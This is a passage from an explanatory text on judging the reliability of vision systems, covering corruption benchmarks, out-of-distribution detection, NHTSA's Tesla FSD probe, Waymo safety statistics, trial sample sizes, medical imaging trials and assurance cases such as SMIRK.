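Sui and colleagues tested 13 vision-language models on 849 multiple-choice questions about images. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities, which gave 80,655 corrupted versions. When a model had been right about the clean image, corruption made it wrong 23% of the time. In these cases its uncertainty rose by 0.106 on average, compared with 0.029 when it stayed right, so a larger rise in uncertainty was some warning of an error. Sui and colleagues also describe dangerous cases, including one in which Gemma3 became more certain as its answers turned wrong.

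The results also show that the warning was weak. When an answer turned from right to wrong, the mismatch rose by 0.679 on average. The mismatch is 1 minus the confidence when the answer is right, and equals the confidence when it is wrong, so the confidences before and after the change add up to 1.679 on average. Since the first can't exceed 1, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was at least 67.9%. A monitor that flags only answers with confidence below 60% would miss many of these errors.

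These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in use, because Sui and colleagues selected the questions partly for their difficulty under corruption. They started with 4,000 and kept those on which corruption changed the answers of three small models, while also favoring varied subject matter. Their score would not often change a buyer's choice between models, because in the published results its correlation with the loss of accuracy across the 13 models is 0.97. The separate measures are more useful for finding the images on which a particular model is confidently wrong.

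### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another kind of monitoring, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, checks whether an image is unlike the training data, regardless of the model's answer. Researchers in this field usually count an image as OOD only if it shows something that belongs to none of the classes the model has learned, not merely if it comes from a different source.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each image and rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, because a model is expected to spread its probability more evenly when no class fits the image. CLIP matches images to text, so Tu and colleagues instead scored each image by how well it matched the name of the best-fitting class. They used ImageNet photographs as the familiar images and five other sets, including nature photographs, places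 and textures, as the unfamiliar ones.

Researchers commonly report AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Tu and colleagues found that, among CLIP models trained on data from the same source, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better at detecting unfamiliar images. They found a weaker relation for ordinary ImageNet classifiers and no clear relation for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. A buyer therefore can't assume that the more accurate of two models will also be better at detecting unfamiliar images.

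Detecting unfamiliarity is also different from detecting error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenes are unfamiliar, and a pedestrian detector fails in 10 of those and in 30 of the 900 familiar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would reject all 100 unfamiliar scenes, but the error rate on accepted scenes would fall only from 4% to 3.3%. A monitor that rejected 100 scenes containing 30 of the 40 errors would lower it to 1.1%. The perfect OOD detector would reject a man in an inflatable costume whom the pedestrian detector had found, and accept a child half hidden behind a parked car whom it had missed. It might also accept a pedestrian in thick fog, because "pedestrian" is a familiar class.

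Unfamiliarity predicts errors much better when they are concentrated in unfamiliar scenes. In the bus example, a miss is 4,000 times as likely in an unmodelled encounter as in a modelled one. An OOD detector also needs no examples of the pedestrian detector's mistakes, which are hard to collect in advance.

However, false alarms can outnumber useful ones when unmodelled conditions are rare. Suppose the company's OOD detector has an FPR@95 of 30% and each encounter is one image. In a million encounters, it would wrongly reject 5% of the 999,000 modelled ones, or about 50,000, and correctly reject 700 of the 1,000 unmodelled ones. With about 71 false alarms for each correct one, many drivers would start to ignore the alarms. Even if drivers heeded every alarm, about 60 misses in unmodelled conditions and 47 in modelled ones would remain, slightly above the limit of 100.

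### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation of Tesla shows what can happen when a monitor fails to detect that the cameras cannot see. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision, and relies entirely on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and alert the driver.

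The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document for that analysis, which has the same title (2026), instead alleges a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

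The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A vehicle that FSD has lost or missed may have no confidence score for a monitor to check, just as a pedestrian without a bounding box has none.

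Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. The monitor's failure rate can't be calculated from nine crashes among three million vehicles, because that count leaves out every occasion when the monitor warned the driver in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so the count may be missing some.

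In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions and requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many of them concern quantities that determine whether a monitor is useful, including the software's thresholds, its counts of correct and false detections, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second, so a correct alert can still come too late.

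NHTSA also asks about false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asks for the reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. It asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. A quieter alert may be reasonable if most alerts are false, but it makes a genuine one easier to overlook.

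Tesla's owner's manual warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that low visibility, including direct sun and fog, "can significantly degrade performance". Another page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, says that if the car detects a blocked camera, it displays an alert and the feature may work less well or become unavailable. Tesla's public statements have been bolder. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". According to NHTSA's closing summary of the earlier investigation (2026), Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. At that point the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update to its degradation software or which cars had it.

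A monitor that uses the same cameras as the detector can fail for the same reason as the detector. Radar would provide a separate check because it can still register a vehicle that glare hides from a camera, and the disagreement between the two sensors would be a warning. Electrek, a news site critical of Tesla, reports Musk's counterargument in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). In messages to the site's editor, Musk wrote that ordinary radar added more noise than information, so cameras alone were safer, though high-resolution radar with cameras would be better still. Noise is a serious concern, since a second sensor that often disagrees wrongly produces more false alarms, but Musk's claim is about measurable error rates and would need test results to support it.

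Some of those results may be in an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency has the document and considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that the document "almost certainly" shows radar catching what cameras miss, but a title is weak evidence for that.

NHTSA asked Tesla to respond by August 12, 2026. When it sent the letter, it had not concluded that the system was defective. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, if the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would decide whether the agency needs to force one.

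## What trials and deployment records can show

Counts of what a system detected and missed on real roads, like those US regulators have asked Tesla for, are the most direct evidence of whether it can be trusted. The bus company can collect them by running its detector on buses whose drivers never see its output, so that a miss harms nobody. This measures the miss rate directly, so the company doesn't have to infer it from a score on altered photographs. But the company needs a very large number of encounters, and the result applies only to the version and conditions in the trial.

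### The rule of three

Let p be the detector's true miss rate and n the number of encounters, and suppose the encounters are independent. The probability of a trial with no misses is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest miss rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, the company sets this probability to 0.05 and solves for p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

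p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the detector misses one pedestrian, the claim may still be true, but the company needs more encounters to support it. It has to find the n at which the probabilities of no misses and of one miss add up to 5%:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

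With p at 1 in 10,000, the answer is about 47,400. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Misses in the trial | Encounters needed | Observed misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 194,400 | 0.62 |

The company has to choose a row before the trial starts. Suppose it planned for 30,000 encounters, saw one miss and extended the trial to 47,400. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then have two chances to pass, and would do so about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

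Many good detectors also fail short trials. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000 comfortably meets the claim, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the company would have to plan for the trial in the last row of the table.

### What counts as one trial

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 120 frames of a pedestrian who is in view for four seconds, so a supplier could report 30,000 frames without a miss after only 250 encounters. The frames are not independent, because a detector that misses a dark coat against a dark hedge in one frame will probably miss it in the next. For 250 encounters without a miss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the miss rate, which is 120 times the 0.01% it would give for 30,000 independent frames.

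Encounters can also resemble one another. On a single journey, the bus passes many people in the same light, through the same dirty lens. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of encounters in each group and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 30,000 encounters come from 300 journeys of 100 each and ρ is 0.05, they are worth only about 5,000 independent ones. The formula is rough for very rare events, but it suggests an upper limit nearer 6 in 10,000 than 1 in 10,000. The company would do better to record a few encounters on each of many journeys.

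The limit on the miss rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the trial. If 300 of the 30,000 encounters took place in fog, a record with no misses shows only that the miss rate in fog is probably below 1%. If the trial ran from May to August and had no fog, it provides no limit for November.

Reviewers who look only at scenes where the detector drew a box will never find a person it missed altogether. The company has to find the pedestrians without using the detector, either by having people watch the footage or by using a second sensor, and should count only the encounters it has checked this way.

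### From bus encounters to driving miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before release.

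Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has since nearly reached the smaller figure. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. But at the 2013 national rate, one would expect only about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with none would barely count as evidence of an improvement. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles. Injury crashes are much more common, so the same miles give a far more precise estimate of their rate.

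Regulators require much less driving before they consider an application. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that companies must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles. With no injury crashes in 50,000 miles, the upper limit on the injury-crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison. An average human driver would have about an 83% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. The requirement can expose a very bad system, but meeting it shows little about injury rates.

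### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's headline result is an 82% reduction in crashes that injure anybody. The table gives rates per million miles.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

For pedestrians, the benchmark predicts about 93 injury crashes over the distance, and Waymo's cars had 7.

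Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. It takes the human benchmark from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. It weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ a good deal within a city. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for them.

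The 32% used in that last adjustment is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still shows an 82% reduction, so the missing reports can't explain the result.

The percentage reduction also depends on how dangerous local human drivers are. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix (0.67 against 0.56), but its reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco (90% against 71%) because human drivers there have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile. A reduction measured in one city is therefore a poor predictor of the reduction in another.

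Waymo could not adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, and its cities get no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls the human standard "unlivable". The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate than average doesn't show that a car is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo uses such a driver as a standard in some of its other research, but says nobody has the mileage data to calculate that driver's crash rate.

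The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and events that weren't crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

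If the human rate and the researchers' judgements are exact, the overall reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes. The two analyses share some data, but the IIHS result makes it hard to attribute Waymo's advantage to Waymo's own choices. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on city streets in these places, but much weaker evidence about computer vision. The cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and they can ask people at a remote centre for help. Not every crash tests perception, either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one crash, with mixed or unclear fault, in which a teenager got out of a moving car and it ran over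 the teenager's foot. A company that sells a camera-only pedestrian detector therefore can't use Waymo's 82% figure as evidence for its own product.

### Closed freeway lanes

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

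NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Only the first is a failure of perception, so even a perfect vision system would not have fixed the second. Waymo changed the software, began returning cars to freeways on June 25 and had updated the whole driverless fleet by June 29.

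The freeway incidents don't contradict the 82% figure. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anybody, even if workers had to jump out of the way.

The problem might not show up even in an average that included freeways. Suppose the cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in general, but 50 times the human rate of 3.77 in closed lanes, where they drive one mile in 10,000. Closed lanes would then add 0.0001 × 50 × 3.77, or about 0.02 crashes per million miles. The total would be about 0.69, and the reduction from the human rate would still round to 82%.

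The incidents also show why events in a fleet aren't independent. The 13 that Waymo described in its July report happened on only three dates. Cars with the same software tend to respond to the same cones in the same way, so a thousand cars passing one closure correctly should count as closer to one success than to a thousand. To test a fix, Waymo would need to count separate closures. If its cars entered none of 300 independently sampled closures, Waymo could be 95% confident that they enter fewer than about 1% of such closures.

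Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrections had not fixed. Outsiders can't calculate the failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly after June. The DMV's decision still seems reasonable, because the agency had evidence of a repeated failure and the 82% was not evidence about freeways. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

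Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that one concerns closed freeway lanes and had no finished remedy. The other followed a collision that happened after a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 driverless cars. The same fleet can have a low rate of injury crashes and still have specific defects serious enough to justify a recall.

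### From stored scans to randomised trials

Developers of medical imaging systems usually begin with a retrospective test, which uses stored images from patients whose diagnosis is known. The test is quick and can include hundreds of cases of a rare disease. But staff may have discarded the worst images, and stored images can't show what doctors will do with the system's answers.

Testing a model at an outside hospital can expose its reliance on features that predict disease only where the training images came from. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. On new X-rays from those systems, it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93.1% of the time, compared with 81.5% at a third system. Networks could identify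 the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, and pneumonia was far more common at one of the two training sources than the other, so recognising the source helped predict the disease.

Prospective studies test the system on new patients as they arrive, with the clinic's own equipment and staff. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) describes such a study of screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand, where the system rejected 21% of 1,838 retinal photographs as too poor to grade. If it found 90% of the disease in the photographs it accepted, and disease was equally common in the rest, it would have immediately flagged only about 71% of the patients with the disease. Refusing to grade a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but some patients had to travel to see a specialist they might not have needed.

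A later prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme had much more favourable results (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022). The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and their rates of correct negative results were nearly equal. The earlier failure was therefore not permanent, but the developers could have learned this only by testing in clinics again.

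Randomised trials add a fair comparison with ordinary care. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two breast screening methods. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

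Finding more cancers isn't enough to show a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. In the final results (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, 2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance for calling AI support no worse. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval is wide because there were only about 175 interval cancers among the 105,000 women.

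MASAI is excellent evidence for that system, with experienced radiologists, in that screening programme. A hospital with different scanners or less experienced staff would still need to test the system locally. The trial also measured the radiologists and the software together. A similar trial on the buses could switch pedestrian warnings on for randomly chosen days, to find out whether drivers then watch the road less carefully. Collisions would be too rare to compare, but the company could measure late braking.

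### When evidence expires

A trial result, like a stress-test result, applies only to the version tested. If the bus company records 5,000 encounters a month and its supplier replaces the detector every month, no version will reach 30,000 encounters.

Waymo combines miles from many software releases in its comparison with human drivers. It says that this is common in vehicle safety research and that it evaluates each release separately before use. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the fleet's overall effect, but it can hide a bad release. If a new version drove 2 million of the 271 million miles and had injury crashes at the full human rate, it would have about 7.5 crashes instead of the 1.3 expected at the fleet's average rate. The pooled reduction in injury crashes would still be about 82%.

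Failures can be limited to particular software releases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers only software released on or after August 20, 2025, and before the November 5 release. On September 22, a car with the affected software slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Records from millions of miles with earlier versions could not have shown how this software would behave.

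Evidence also goes out of date when the software stays the same, because the lens gets scratched, the city installs brighter street lamps, or a new kind of scooter becomes popular. Waiting for misses is a slow way to notice these changes. If staff check 1,000 encounters a week and the miss rate is 1 in 20,000, they will see about one miss every 20 weeks, or one every seven weeks if the rate triples. The company should also watch faster signals, such as image brightness, the share of low-confidence detections and how often drivers brake without a warning. These signals can show when to label new footage, although they can't measure the miss rate.

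The company could agree in advance which events require a new test:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the detector or changes its threshold | All stored encounters, plus a new sample from the road |
| The company changes the camera, its position or the image compression | New footage from the changed equipment |
| Buses start running on new routes, in new seasons or at new hours | A sample from the added conditions |
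| The definition of a pedestrian changes | Stored encounters with corrected labels |
| The faster signals drift, or a driver reports a miss | A targeted sample of similar scenes |

Re-running stored footage makes frequent updates practical, because a new detector can process labelled encounters overnight and people need to inspect only those where its output differs from the old detector's. This works less well for a system that steers, since a different decision would have changed what the cameras saw next. The footage also stops being a fair test if the supplier trains on it or repeatedly adjusts the detector to pass.

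A repair also needs its own test. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now examining whether Waymo's school bus update worked, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. A general crash record would not show whether the update worked, since a car can pass a stopped school bus many times before anybody is hurt. Waymo would have to count how often its cars meet a school bus with the stop arm out, and how often they wait.

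## How evidence is combined into a justified trust claim

The bus company now has corruption scores, miss rates in real fog, results for each group of pedestrians, a report from the team that tried to fool the detector, and the record of a road trial. None of these alone shows that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the company can't add them up because they measure different things. Engineers usually combine such results in an assurance case, which connects each piece of evidence to the claim.

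### Claims, assumptions and defeaters

An assurance case divides the main claim into sub-claims narrow enough for a test, a record or an inspection to support. It also lists each sub-claim's assumptions and the findings that would defeat it.

Suppose one sub-claim is that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 20,000 pedestrians in fog with at least 100 metres of visibility. The evidence is a set of encounters labelled by people, and relying on it means assuming that the labellers found every pedestrian. If they overlooked 1 in 1,000 and the detector missed the same people, its true miss rate would be at least 1 in 1,000, even if it detected every labelled pedestrian. A second sensor that registered pedestrians missing from the labels would therefore defeat the sub-claim.

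Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building such a case for a machine-learning component, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages:

1. Define what the component must do for the whole system to be safe.
2. Turn this into requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
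5. Test it on data that had no influence on its training.
6. Install it and test the whole system.

Each stage after the first ends with a written argument that its results are good enough for the next, and the full process produces 34 documents.

### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector checks whether the part of the image containing the detected pedestrian resembles the training images. If both checks succeed, the car brakes.

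The operating conditions are about the easiest possible, with a single-lane country road, a clear day with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. The case still needed all 34 documents and about 185 gigabytes of simulated images and labels.

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images of simple shapes and three simulated people who were not in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

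| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved that problem, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians about eighteenfold because it also rejected real people, mostly the construction worker. Misses on him rose from 54 to 2,600 in about 69,000 images, while misses on the woman rose from 74 to 87. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the detector may have rejected him because of his work clothes. SMIRK still passed because the overall miss rate was below 7%.

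Two systems can use the same kind of monitor with opposite effects on the miss rate. When SMIRK's anomaly detector rejects an image, the car doesn't brake. Borg and colleagues chose this because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do little when the car brakes suddenly for no reason. The bus company's monitor warns the driver instead, so an unfamiliar image leads to more caution rather than less.

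In simulation, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 20 and 15 metres from the car, so even a detector that never misses a pedestrian can't prevent every collision.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their case. They did not systematically analyse how it would carry over to a real car, and they say that nobody should use SMIRK in one. The simulator contains only what somebody adds to it, so the network was exposed to very few of the objects that might be mistaken for people. All the simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature. The anomaly detector was unreliable within 10 metres, so the developers switched it off at that range. The case also does not cover attacks.

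The limits themselves are weakly justified. The accuracy requirement of 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues then confirmed in tests that SMIRK could meet it. Those tests are evidence that the target is achievable, but they don't show that a system with 93% accuracy is safe enough for pedestrians.

### Why sound results may not form a chain

A supplier might argue that its network scores well on corrupted images, that networks with good scores work well in fog, and that a detector built on this network will therefore keep pedestrians safe in fog. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that such a chain can fail even if each step is well supported. In symbols:

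Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Warr(C) means that the evidence for inference C is strong enough for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second. To find the weak joins, Reynolds describes each result by five features and checks whether the end of one inference matches the start of the next. Here is the check for a corruption score and the buses:

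| Feature | Corruption score | Use on the buses |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A network that classifies photographs | A detector with its camera, image compression and threshold |
| Population | ImageNet photographs | Pedestrians on the company's routes |
| Conditions | Computed fog at five severities | Real fog, as often as it occurs |
| Outcome | Wrong label, relative to AlexNet | Pedestrian not reported in time |
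| Period | Date of the test | The following year |

The two columns differ in every row, and each difference needs its own evidence. Agnihotri and colleagues compared computed and real fog, which addresses the third row, but they found a correlation of only 0.349, and their models labelled pixels instead of detecting people.

A chain can also fail when every feature matches. In an example with invented numbers, the company tests two detectors on the same million encounters and records how often the driver notices a pedestrian the detector missed.

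| | Missed by detector | Noticed by driver | Missed by both | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 900 | 855 | 45 | 90 |
| Detector B | 100 | 45 | 55 | 10 |

Across both detectors, the driver notices 900 of the 1,000 missed pedestrians, or 90%. Someone who applied this average to each detector would predict that B leaves 10 pedestrians unnoticed and A leaves 90. In fact B leaves more than A, because most of the people it misses are in thick fog, where the driver can't see them either. The company needs the driver's success rate for each detector separately:

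P(both miss | detector) = P(detector misses | detector) × P(driver misses | detector misses, detector)

Reynolds makes the same point about lawyers who check AI-written memos. If better systems make subtler errors, an average catch rate overstates how much checking helps with those systems.

Direct evidence can make a doubtful chain of inference unnecessary. If the company measures the miss rate in real fog on its own buses, it no longer needs to infer that rate from a corruption score. But a low miss rate in that trial wouldn't show that the corruption score was a good predictor. To test that, the company would need corruption scores and on-road miss rates for several detectors, because one detector can't show a correlation.

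The evidence is also split between the supplier, which knows what images the detector was trained on, and the company, which knows its routes and drivers. If the supplier won't say whether the training data included fog, the company can't treat a good score in fog as evidence that the detector copes with unfamiliar conditions. Reynolds regards a claim that nobody is in a position to test as a defect in an argument.

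An assurance case should also allow for claims that remain unresolved. Reynolds gives invented results for a legal research tool that must produce defective final memos no more than 3% of the time. One defective memo in 200 supports the claim. Two in 200 leave it unresolved, because the true rate could be as high as 3.11%, and 18 in 200 defeat it. Likewise, if the bus company finds its claim supported in rain, defeated at dusk and unresolved in fog, it should approve the detector only for rain.

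### One combined reliability score

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, take a much simpler approach. They measure five properties of a model on scales where higher is better and the maximum is 1, then average the scores. The table shows how they calculate each score, with invented results for two models.

| Property | Score | Model A | Model B |
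|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | Share of images classified correctly | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Accuracy on shifted images ÷ in-distribution accuracy, averaged over three shifts | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under attack ÷ in-distribution accuracy | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 1 − 2 × average expected calibration error | 0.90 | 0.80 |
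| Out-of-distribution detection | Average AUROC of four detection methods | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **Combined score** | Average of the five | **0.74** | **0.74** |

Corso and colleagues calculated these scores for more than 500 models on wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue images. Combining models into an ensemble raised the best combined score by about 0.12 on average, and fine-tuning large pre-trained models raised it by about 0.08. Only adversarial training consistently improved resistance to attack.

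The study also found that the five properties were mostly unrelated. For most pairs, one score explained less than 20% of the variation in the other, although models that were more robust to shift also tended to be better calibrated on all three tasks. A buyer who knows only a model's corruption score therefore knows little about the other four properties and has good reason to measure them too.

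A combined score takes little work to compute and ranks hundreds of models by a fixed rule, whereas writing hundreds of assurance cases to draw up a shortlist would be impractical. But the average lets a strength in one property cancel a weakness in another. Models A and B have the same score, yet A would be a poor choice for a content filter that people try to evade and might be the better choice for a laboratory microscope. Corso and colleagues say that the weights should depend on the application, although they use equal weights throughout. Different weights would change the ranking, but a high enough score elsewhere could still make up for a dangerous weakness. A buyer can avoid this by setting a minimum for each property before looking at the average.

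The score also has no pass mark. Corso and colleagues note that some aviation systems must fail less than once in a billion hours, while far more failures are acceptable in some medical settings. They also note that safety depends on the whole system in use.

An assurance case can set the pass mark and treat one serious weakness as decisive. But it takes much more work and covers only one system in one use, and its quality depends on the judgement of the people who write and check it. The company could sensibly use the combined score to choose a few candidates, then write an assurance case only for the detector it intends to install.

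### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It covers natural variation and attacks in separate paragraphs. One deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to handle them. The other deals with outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses, including with adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or name a benchmark that a system must pass.

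These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by section A of the Act's Annex I. Motor vehicles are in section B, which leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the bus detector.

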